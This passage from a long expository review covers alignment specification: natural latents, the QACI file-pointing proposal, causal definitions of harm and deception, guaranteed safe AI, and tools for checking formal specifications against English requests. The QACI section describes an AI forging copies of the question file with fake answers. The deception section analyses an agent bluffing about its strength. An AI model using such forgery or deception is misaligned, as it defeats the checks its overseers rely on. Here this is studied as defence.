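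Real measurements rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem also covers approximate cases. If the mediation condition fails by ε₁ bits and the redundancy condition by ε₂, the other agent's variable determines the concept to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Suppose each thermometer can be off by any whole number of degrees up to three. Readings of 19, 20 and 21 then fit both temperatures equally well, and they come up 3/7 of the time, so a single reading leaves 0.43 bits of uncertainty on average. The limit is twice that, 0.86 bits, which is almost useless because the temperature has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. With ten readings at each end, the ten at one end leave the temperature uncertain only if they all fall in the overlap. The average uncertainty is then (3/7)¹⁰, or about 0.0002 bits, and the limit is about 0.0004.

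This considerably weakens de Blanc's first example. Well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium all give nearly the same temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about another. A quantum model that makes the same predictions about those portions and accounts for the connection between them must contain something equivalent to temperature, even if it contains no atoms. A goal about temperature can therefore still apply after the change of physics if its programmers define temperature as what the portions have in common rather than as the movement of atoms.

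### Whether the important concepts qualify

Categories can qualify too. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier post, divides dogs into random groups of a thousand or more. Each group is large enough to estimate the general properties of dogs, and once those are known, one group reveals little more about another.

However, *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and rarely dealing with concepts such as friendship, loyalty or goodness. Even concepts of everyday objects may not be natural latents. One commenter on the post points out that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asks whether someone who sets an ant trap is dishonest. The trap deceives the ants, but most people wouldn't call the person dishonest, perhaps because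 they don't regard ants as partners in communication. An AI much more capable than people might have a different view of who counts as a partner.

Trust shows how a concept can fail the conditions. Suppose the evidence is that someone lends a colleague money and shares secrets with them. A single loan proves little, since people also lend money out of politeness. More observations would help if the other influences on them were independent, as the thermometers' errors were. But a polite person is polite on every occasion, so even a thousand observations may not separate trust from politeness. Similarly, if all the thermometers stood in the sun, adding more of them would not remove its effect. Two models that agree about all this behaviour are then guaranteed to share only some mixture of trust and politeness.

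The missing friend is a more extreme case, because none of the available evidence determines whether they are happy. The theorem doesn't require anyone to have made the observations, so they could be the states of the friend's brain on two different days. The two models would then have to make the same predictions about those states, but nobody could check whether they do.

A concept that qualifies still has to be found in the AI's model. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't identify which part of the model to read, and Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the agents to work out which words refer to which latents. The AI's goal also has to use the concept. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth distinguishes using a concept in a goal from merely keeping track of what people mean by a word.

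Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is a rival account of shared concepts. *Elementary condensation*, a LessWrong introduction, summarises it as the claim that any two agents that divide up the same data well enough will arrive at the same concepts. But *Condensation and relevance* notes that this theory also assumes agreement about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Either theory could therefore explain why a person and an AI share a concept of temperature, but both theories have more trouble with a concept that no agreed set of observations defines.

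### Pointing at a file

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, try to avoid defining diamonds or values. In their proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a person receives a file q with unique contents and later produces an answer file, all before the AI starts. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained a different text q′, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

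The definition works roughly like this:

1. Take a hypothesis about physics, in the form of a program that generates a whole universe.
2. Find the file q in that universe.
3. Replace q with q′, leave everything else as it was, and run the universe forward.
4. Find the person's answer and read it as a mathematical function that gives each action a score from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the scores from all the hypotheses and all the places where q might be, with more weight on the simpler ones.

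The answer can be a formula that contains further questions for the same person, asked in the same way, so they don't have to solve everything in one sitting.

A file is easier to specify than a diamond because its author knows every bit of it. The file is the same string of bits whether a hypothesis describes the world with atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet.

But the string has to be found in a description of an entire universe. Leake and Persson do this with a pair of programs, f and g. The first separates a state of the world into the file b and a record τ of everything else, and the second puts any file of the same length back together with that record. The pair must satisfy

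f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ)

for every possible file b′. In effect, f might describe how to read a particular part of a laptop's memory, and g how to overwrite that part and nothing else. A pair gets more weight if the programs are short and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original.

These weights deal with accidental matches. The string 101 turns up by chance at about one in eight positions on a disk full of random bits, but a string of a thousand random bits almost never does. A complicated f could still "find" the file anywhere by reading unrelated bits and applying a list of corrections. That list would be about as long as the file, so if the file is long, f gets a tiny weight.

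Deliberate copies are harder to exclude. Anyone who knows q, including the AI after it starts, could fill the world with copies of it, each with a fake person who gives a convenient answer. Leake and Persson have several defences:

- **Time:** among the states of the world where f and g work, the definition picks the closest in time, which is meant to rule out later forgeries.
- **Order:** the programmers make one record before they create q and another after it but before they start the AI. A valid location for q must fit between the two.
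- **Signature:** the answer must start with a hash of its own text combined with q′. The hash is slow to compute, so that f can't cheaply invent a signed answer.

Leake and Persson don't yet have a formal way to prevent f and g, or the AI, from computing the hash. The time rule can also fail for answers. In the altered world, someone else, perhaps another AI, might read q′ and write a correctly signed answer before the person does.

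Honest copies can cause trouble too. Suppose f finds q in a backup that the person never opens. Replacing the backup doesn't change what the person reads, so nobody answers q′. Some complicated f will still extract a spurious signed answer from unrelated bits, with a tiny weight. But Leake and Persson rescale the answers from each location of q so that their weights add up to 1, to avoid penalising a location whose answer is hard to find. The spurious answers therefore receive the backup's full weight, and a backup may be as easy to describe as the original.

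Even with every copy excluded, no real computer could work out the scores, because that would mean simulating whole universes. The AI has to guess what the person would have answered, and a checker could not test whether the guess was right.

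## Formal definitions of harm and deception, and the cases that break them

Leake and Persson try to avoid defining what people value, but other researchers have defined concepts, including harm and deception, in terms a computer can apply. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that people should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Lawmakers have not done so. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful".

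### Harm compared with a default action

On the account of harm that philosophers discuss most, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that calculate each variable from the variables that influence it. Anyone with the model can change an action and work out what would have followed. The harm is

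h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have occurred instead. The other symbols are:

- a is the actual action, x the circumstances it could not affect, and y the actual outcome.
- ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment.
- P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened.
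- U measures how good a result is for the person affected. Because of the "max", an alternative outcome counts only if the person would have been better off with it.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so a system that compares only survival rates ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

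The formula reflects this preference. Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after the treatment but would have recovered without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, because 20% of patients are allergic to treatment 2 and half of those would have recovered untreated.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. If all of them would have died of the disease, the harm would be 0, and if all of them would have recovered, it would be 0.2. A clinical trial can't distinguish these three cases, because the survival rates are the same in each and no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. Harm in this sense is a latent variable whose value depends on the causal model as well as the data.

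Once harm is quantified, a system can weigh it separately from benefit. Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is the strength of the system's aversion to it. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, choosing a lower dose than the one with the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, every objective that scores only actions and their outcomes has some change of circumstances after which maximising it causes needless harm, even if the system retrains.

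### Harm measured against a default outcome

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Let u(o) be the utility of outcome o, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the default utility. An action x that ends in outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- **H2:** there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′), such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

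The harm is strict if a further condition also holds:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened after x′.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because "caused" has the technical meaning from Halpern's work on causation. To test whether x caused o, one replaces x with x′ and may also hold some other variables at their actual values. If o′ results for at least one choice of variables to hold, x counts as a cause.

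### Harm that would have happened anyway

In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison it did him no harm.

Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by giving their model separate variables for death by heart attack and death by cannonball. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

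Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by ignoring some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. If the calculation leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, then Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. But someone has to decide which effects to leave out, as another pair of their examples shows:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing the $2 he has.
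- Alice shoots Bob dead, which stops Eve from torturing him to death.

The same equations describe both cases, but the theft seems to harm Bob and the shot arguably doesn't. Richens and colleagues leave out the effect on Eve for the theft and include it for the shot. Beckers and colleagues object that being free to choose which effects to include lets a modeller tailor the result.

Their own definition also leads to strange conclusions. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, but suppose the officer attempted the rescue, the soldier survives. By this definition, the officer therefore strictly harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever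 the officer did.

### Failing to give a benefit

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default to Robin's utility without clubs, so H1 fails and there is no harm. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs every season, they would set the default to his utility with clubs, and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, they say a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

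Richens and colleagues do the same with a default action. A friend's default is to give nothing, while a shop assistant's is to hand over the clubs that the customer has already paid for.

The verdict in these examples depends on a judgement about what someone is entitled to expect, which neither formula supplies. Both papers acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues consider this a strength because it shows what people are disagreeing about. For example, two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life may be using different defaults. That is useful in a debate, but a checker needs one value for the default d, so whoever enters it decides the moral question.

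### A treatment that kills a few patients

The choice of default matters just as much for the two treatments. With the same assumptions about patients, Richens and colleagues' formula gives these shares of patients harmed:

| What the patient gets | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
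| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

A hospital could reduce the measured harm from treatment 2 to zero by making it the standard treatment and using standard treatment as the default. Beckers and colleagues raise a similar objection. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If the guidelines set the default, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that this means only that the action was no worse than itself, and that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient usually wants a comparison with no treatment. That reading is reasonable, but a checker can't infer it from the formula.

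Beckers and colleagues' definition gives different figures. If the default is survival and the model records whether the drug or the disease killed each patient, treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease, just as the heart attack harmed Batman. But if both treatments are available, treatment 1 also harms the 16% of patients who die after taking it and would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that doctors don't normally call a drug harmful because another would have worked better for some patients.

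The actions included in the model can also change the verdict. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If its only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more badly, the self-driving car harmed him but not strictly. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if he had been alerted. If the model includes alerting him and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer can therefore disagree about whether the harm was strict even when they use the same definition and the same default.

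### Deception in causal games

Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in a 2023 paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. It follows a philosophical definition, on which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the formal version and try it out in two small games. Each game is a causal model in which some variables are the agents' decisions and others are their scores. An agent's policy is its rule for making decisions. The definitions refer only to behaviour:

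- **Belief:** an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
- **Intention:** an agent intends to cause an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- **Deception:** S deceives T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the statement although it is false, and S does not believe it.

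In one game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which it is, but T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees which and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S scores 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. S's best policy is always to defend, because T then does best by not attacking.

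This policy is deceptive when S is weak. T falsely believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S defends in order to prevent an attack, because if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and score 3 instead of 2. S also doesn't believe that it is strong. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed it.

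Defining belief by behaviour lets us identify an AI's beliefs without looking inside it, but it misses deception that affects no decision. Suppose T has no troops, so it can't attack regardless of what it learns. Under this definition, T has no belief about S's strength, so S can't deceive T about it, even if T goes on to tell everyone that S is strong. Likewise, a chatbot that told a user a false story wouldn't count as deceiving them if the user had nothing to decide.

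The definition can also be too broad, because it doesn't require S to cause the false belief. Suppose a salesperson offers a discount to persuade a customer to buy a coat. The salesperson knows the coat isn't wool, but the customer has misread the label and wouldn't buy it unless they thought it was. The salesperson intentionally causes the purchase, so all the conditions hold, even if the salesperson never noticed the customer's mistake.

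Intention depends on a comparison with an alternative policy, so choosing that policy raises a problem like that of choosing the default in harm. In the game, the natural alternative is the honest policy of defending only when strong. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception and needs such a reference policy as an input. When they used it in training to reject deceptive policies, S learned the best honest policy in both games. A rival method that removes S's influence on T during training worked in the war game but failed in the other, where S could score only by giving T information. The tests are very simple. Each game has one round, T's policy is fixed, and the program tries every possible situation, which would be impractical for a chatbot.

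### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems satisfy safety specifications, possibly including definitions of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who include Halpern, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
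- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Handwritten specifications of limited properties are at level 3. Level 4 combines logic with neural networks that recognise human concepts, such as stop signs.

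Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and hard to formalise. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of what happens to people who follow its advice. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking it once a capable AI optimises for the substitute. They base their case for starting now on bounded tasks, such as ensuring that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even if they can't define what it means to recognise every object correctly.

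The DNA synthesiser example shows that the difficulty of specifying harm depends on how broadly the task is defined. "Make no sequence on this list" is easy to formalise, but it allows any dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, which rejects any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to human health. This version needs a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which biologists only partly understand.

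Critics argue that most of the difficulty lies in building the world model and defining harm, and that a proof does little to reduce it. Andrew Dickson made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as "challenging to construct".

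Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about world models in three ways. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This avoids overstating the guarantee but can make it weak. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability is only about 37% after 1,000 steps.

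Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires that accurate world models be possible. But a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of everything the AI might do, whereas an AI pursuing one plan has to predict only that plan's effects. The AI's model might also be unreadable, and they themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest allowing for a whole set of possible human behaviours instead, which is safer but makes useful actions harder to approve.

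Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best argument for writing the model down, since outsiders can then criticise it. But the argument doesn't show that anyone can make the model accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, with cybersecurity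 as the first application, and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA also moved £18 million of funding from training specialised AI models to these tools. In an interview with ARIA (2025), a programme leader explained that many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would probably arrive through ordinary AI progress. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

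The change of direction partly reflects which specifications people can already write. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified software, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even when it ran on a manned helicopter. Specifications for this kind of software cover things like memory and permissions, not harm. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and their assumptions, which is close to the critics' view.

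The thesis still includes more ambitious specifications, some of which limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for some systems. A car that does nothing at high speed will probably crash, so almost anything else it does looks harmless by comparison. A power-grid controller that could prevent a blackout but does nothing also causes no harm by this measure, even if the operator installed it to prevent blackouts.

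### Specifying something simpler than human values

Another response is to keep human values out of the main specification and write it in lower-level terms, such as electrical signals or molecules. The engineering argument is that complicated specifications are likely to contain mistakes and make programs and proofs more complicated too. If every pair of requirements can interact, 10 requirements produce 45 pairs and 20 produce 190. Human values resemble an old program that nobody designed to be understood, which is the kind of thing engineers try especially hard to keep out of a specification.

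A proof can sometimes use a long definition without its conclusion depending on whether that definition is correct. A proof about a C program normally relies on a long formal definition of C, and a mistake in that definition can make the result worthless. If engineers also verify the compiler and the processor, they can state the final theorem in terms of the signals entering and leaving the chip. The definition of C then appears only inside the proof, where a mistake will either make the proof fail or make no difference to the signals. Similarly, an AI might use a detailed model of people internally while its designers prove only that it meets some simpler goal.

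A specification centred on humans also raises a moral problem, because it may preserve its authors' prejudices about who matters. Authors 150 years ago might have included only their own race, and today's authors might wrongly exclude animals or future AIs. But leaving people out doesn't make a specification neutral. One about molecules doesn't require an AI to protect anyone unless its authors chose those molecules with someone's safety in mind.

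The comparison with C also works only if the simpler goal captures what people want. Engineers care about the definition of C because it affects what the chip does, so a theorem about the chip covers everything they need. But people mostly care about harm for its own sake, rather than for its effect on something simpler. A proof that a DNA synthesiser makes nothing on a list is well worth having, but it is easier than proving that the machine harms nobody, because it guarantees less. Biologists still need the ordinary concept of harm to decide what belongs on the list.

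## Comparing the formal text with the original words

Someone has to compare every formal specification with the words it came from, just as a biologist has to compare a list of forbidden DNA sequences with what people mean by harm. Software can do part of this work, and how much depends on what is available to compare the specification with.

### Why a machine can't finish the comparison

A prover can't compare a specification with the author's intention. It can't use the English request instead, because the request has no exact meaning for a machine to check against. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) therefore leaves the final check to the user. A program could translate the request into logic, but someone would then have to check the translation.

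Software requests are harder to compare with their formal versions than theorems are. Lahiri distinguishes autoformalisation, which translates a complete text, from intent formalisation, which starts from a request that leaves things out. For example, no word in "sort these records" corresponds to the part of a specification that determines which of two records named Smith comes first.

Formal text can at least be easy to read. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system that builds a specification from small named conditions. One task is to decide whether a single bomb, which clears its row and column, can destroy every wall in a grid. The system first writes the main condition in terms of `ValidPos` (the bomb is inside the grid) and `WipesAll` (the bomb destroys every wall), then defines each separately. A person can compare each short definition with one phrase of the request.

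Examples from the user can expose a misreading early. Suppose a model defines `ValidPos` with positions counted from 0, but the user's example gives row 1, column 1 as the answer for a one-cell grid. A solver can show that the example fails however `WipesAll` is defined, so Expecto rejects `ValidPos` before defining `WipesAll`. When names are good, a reader may check the name and skip the definition.

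### When a trusted formal version exists

Benchmarks for AI translation of mathematics often include a reference for each statement, which is a formal version that people have already checked. Requiring a new translation to match the reference character by character would reject many correct answers, since translators can choose different variable names or put the assumptions in another order. The natural alternative is to prove that the translation and the reference imply each other.

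Testing whether two statements imply each other accepts too many pairs, because any two provable statements imply each other. With a better prover, more unrelated pairs pass. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which now has a proof in Lean.

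*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, a widely used test that tries to prove each of two formal statements from the other, using a few fixed strategies. Most of these strategies start from the other statement, but a strategy can still finish the proof from library facts alone. Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements, such as "n × 1 = n for every natural number n" and "s = s for every string s". BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them. On 2,236 other pairs that people had labelled as different, it wrongly accepted 2 pairs in its standard form and 16 with a language model helping to find proofs.

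Li and colleagues restrict the proof instead of the prover. Two statements count as the same only if each can turn into the other through steps of four kinds:

- **Rearranging the logic**, for example from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B, then C".
- **Rewriting with a library theorem** that states an equation or an "if and only if", for example from "n is odd" to "n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2".
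- **Changing variables**, for example by putting a particular value in place of a variable.
- **Weakening**, for example from "A and B" to "A".

The last two can lose information, so the rule requires a chain in both directions. The rule also has a loophole, because some library theorems apply only under certain conditions, and a proof that those conditions hold can bring in unrelated facts. Li and colleagues therefore wrote programs that inspect the finished proof and reject it if it doesn't make real use of the other statement.

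When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for proofs without restrictions, it proved both directions of the equivalence for 45 of 104 pairs that they considered different. Their inspection program accepted none of these pairs. With the best prompt, the program accepted 330 of 407 pairs that they considered the same. The zero is less impressive than it looks. People had originally labelled all 104 pairs equivalent, and Li and colleagues reviewed 88 of them because their own tools had not accepted them. A fairer test is a set of 50 pairs that they built, for example by adding a true claim to a statement. BEq+ accepted 44 of these, and their own search program accepted none.

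Failing to find a proof that two statements are equivalent doesn't show that they differ. Yu and colleagues' system, ACE, therefore can judge a pair equivalent, inequivalent or inconclusive. It compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, and it needs a formal justification to judge a pair equivalent or inequivalent. ACE judged none of 50 unrelated pairs equivalent. But of 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues considered faithful to the same sentence, it judged only 57% to 59% equivalent and about 32% inequivalent. Under its rules, for example, a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 are different statements.

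The reference doesn't settle how strict to be. "f is a constant function" could mean that all values of f agree, or that there is some value that f always takes. These readings differ for the function from the empty set to itself, which satisfies the first because it has no values that could disagree, but fails the second because there is no value for it to take. Whether this matters depends on what the author meant.

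More seriously, a translation that repeats a mistake in the reference still passes. Someone had to check the reference against the original words, and Poiroux and colleagues consider the most reliable method to be review by people who know the proof assistant and its library. Most software requests have no reference, because a user who had a correct formal specification would not need another.

### Restricting the English

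If the request uses only words and grammar with fixed meanings, a program can translate it by rule. Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, built such a translator inside Lean. It uses a lexicon, which gives each word a grammatical role and a meaning:

- "Four" is a noun phrase that means the number 4.
- "Even" is an adjective that means Lean's property of being even.
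- "Is" needs a noun phrase on its left and an adjective on its right, and applies the adjective to the noun phrase.

Lean reads "four is even" by joining "is" and "even" into a fragment that still needs a noun phrase on its left. Adding "four" completes the sentence, with the meaning even(4). The same method faithfully translates the false sentence "every natural is even" into the claim that every natural number is even.

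Lean keeps a record of the lexicon entries and grammar rules it used, so a reviewer can see how it interpreted each word and needs to review each entry only once, however many sentences use it. An entry can still be wrong, and although the record contains the bad definition, a person has to notice it. Gordon and Matskevich describe someone redefining "monotone" as a property that every function has, which makes "addone is monotone" trivial to prove.

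The grammar can also give a sentence the wrong meaning, even when every word is defined correctly. In PENG, an earlier restricted English that follows the conventions of formal logic, "the signal is not yellow or blue" means "the signal is either not yellow, or blue". A blue signal satisfies this, although most English speakers would take the sentence to rule it out. Gordon and Matskevich use rules from linguistics to avoid such surprises, but some sentences are ambiguous for people too. For example, "every child ate a pizza" could describe one pizza or many.

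They tested the translator on ten specifications from the textbook *Verified Functional Algorithms*. Seven came with English descriptions. The translator handled four of these unchanged and two after rewording. The seventh needed both rewording and some lexicon entries selected by hand. One rewording changed "Insertion sort makes a list sorted" to "sort sorts any list of naturals". They wrote the English for the other three specifications themselves. All ten results were logically equivalent to the textbook's formal versions. They left out "multisets in a nested union can be swapped" because they doubted that most readers could understand it without the formula a ∪ (b ∪ c) = b ∪ (a ∪ c).

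Gordon and Matskevich reject machine learning for this task because nobody can guarantee that a learned translation is sensible, or fix how the system interprets one particular word. But their own method makes users rephrase a request until the grammar accepts it, and someone has to judge whether the new sentence means the same as the original. Someone also has to have defined every word, so the method suits "sorted" much better than "courteous".

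### Translating back into English

Language models accept any English, so they can compare a specification with the request as the user wrote it. The simplest way is to show a model both texts and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that this biases the answer, because a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, uses back-translation to keep the two apart:

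1. One model, the informaliser, receives the formal text without the request and writes down in English what it guarantees.
2. A second model, the judge, receives the request and this English account without the formal text, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The formal contract requires `a` to be non-empty and then requires:

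`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

In Dafny, a range includes its start position but excludes its end position. If `a` is `[7, 8, 9]`, the contract therefore requires `c` to be `[7, 8]`, when it should be `[8, 9]`. A program that removes the last element passes verification. The informaliser wrote that `c` contains every element except the last, and the judge flagged the mismatch because the request was to remove the first.

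Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text, written in Dafny or one of the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the faulty pairs by introducing an error into a correct one, such as negating a theorem or changing a number. If they had edited only the faulty texts, a judge could have scored well by detecting edits without understanding the texts. So they also edited correct texts in ways that preserve meaning, such as adding "and true" or a double negation. These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs. For Dafny and Lean, they kept a rewrite only if a machine could prove it equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewrite rules that are valid for every statement.

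They measured macro recall, which averages the share of faithful pairs a method accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro recall is 50%.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call to a model | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
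| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck's judge has the same list as the single call in the second row, so that row is the fairer comparison. The list alone accounts for between two-fifths and just over half of claimcheck's advantage over the plain single call.

Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the tool at a time. When the informaliser could see the request, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points and the share of faulty pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as expected if the informaliser had begun to describe what the user wanted instead of what the contract required. Removing the back-translation from the version in which the judge sees the formal text lowered performance by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the list made almost no difference, so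 the tool's performance did not depend simply on having the answers in the list.

Macro recall gives equal weight to accepting a faulty statement and rejecting a faithful one, though one mistake may do much more harm than the other. Most of claimcheck's gain over the second row came from accepting more faithful texts. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single call with the list, so it missed nearly three times as many. This is a bad trade if a missed fault does more damage than an unnecessary review.

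The gain is also smaller with a stronger judge. In a comparison where every judge could see the formal text, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, gained only 0.6 to 3.9. With this judge, claimcheck stayed within a point of a single call with the list. That single call also scored higher on all four languages than the full claimcheck did with its usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so choosing a better judge can matter more than adding a step. Amster and colleagues did not test the stronger judge without the formal text, so it might still benefit from the full version.

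Earlier evidence for back-translation is mixed. Mathesis, which presents a system for translating mathematics into Lean, tested both methods with DeepSeek-V3. Back-translation scored 0.65 and the other method 0.85 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The texts in claimcheck's benchmark are all short, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of the faulty ones are simple negations, which are easy to catch.

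A blind back-translation is also useful without the judge, because someone who can't read Dafny can compare "every element except the last" with their own request and see the mistake. But they still rely on the informaliser. If it misread the range as dropping the first element, neither they nor the judge would be able to detect the error.

### Adding numerical checks

Calculation can reveal some errors that no comparison of wording would catch. Mei and Douglas (*Beyond LLM Judge*, 2026) are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, into Lean. They accept a statement if GPT-5.5 judges it faithful, both on direct reading and after a back-translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and if it passes two mechanical checks. One of the mechanical checks looks for statements that are trivially true, including those with contradictory assumptions.

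The other evaluates the statement at sampled points. Take the formula

Γ(s) Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

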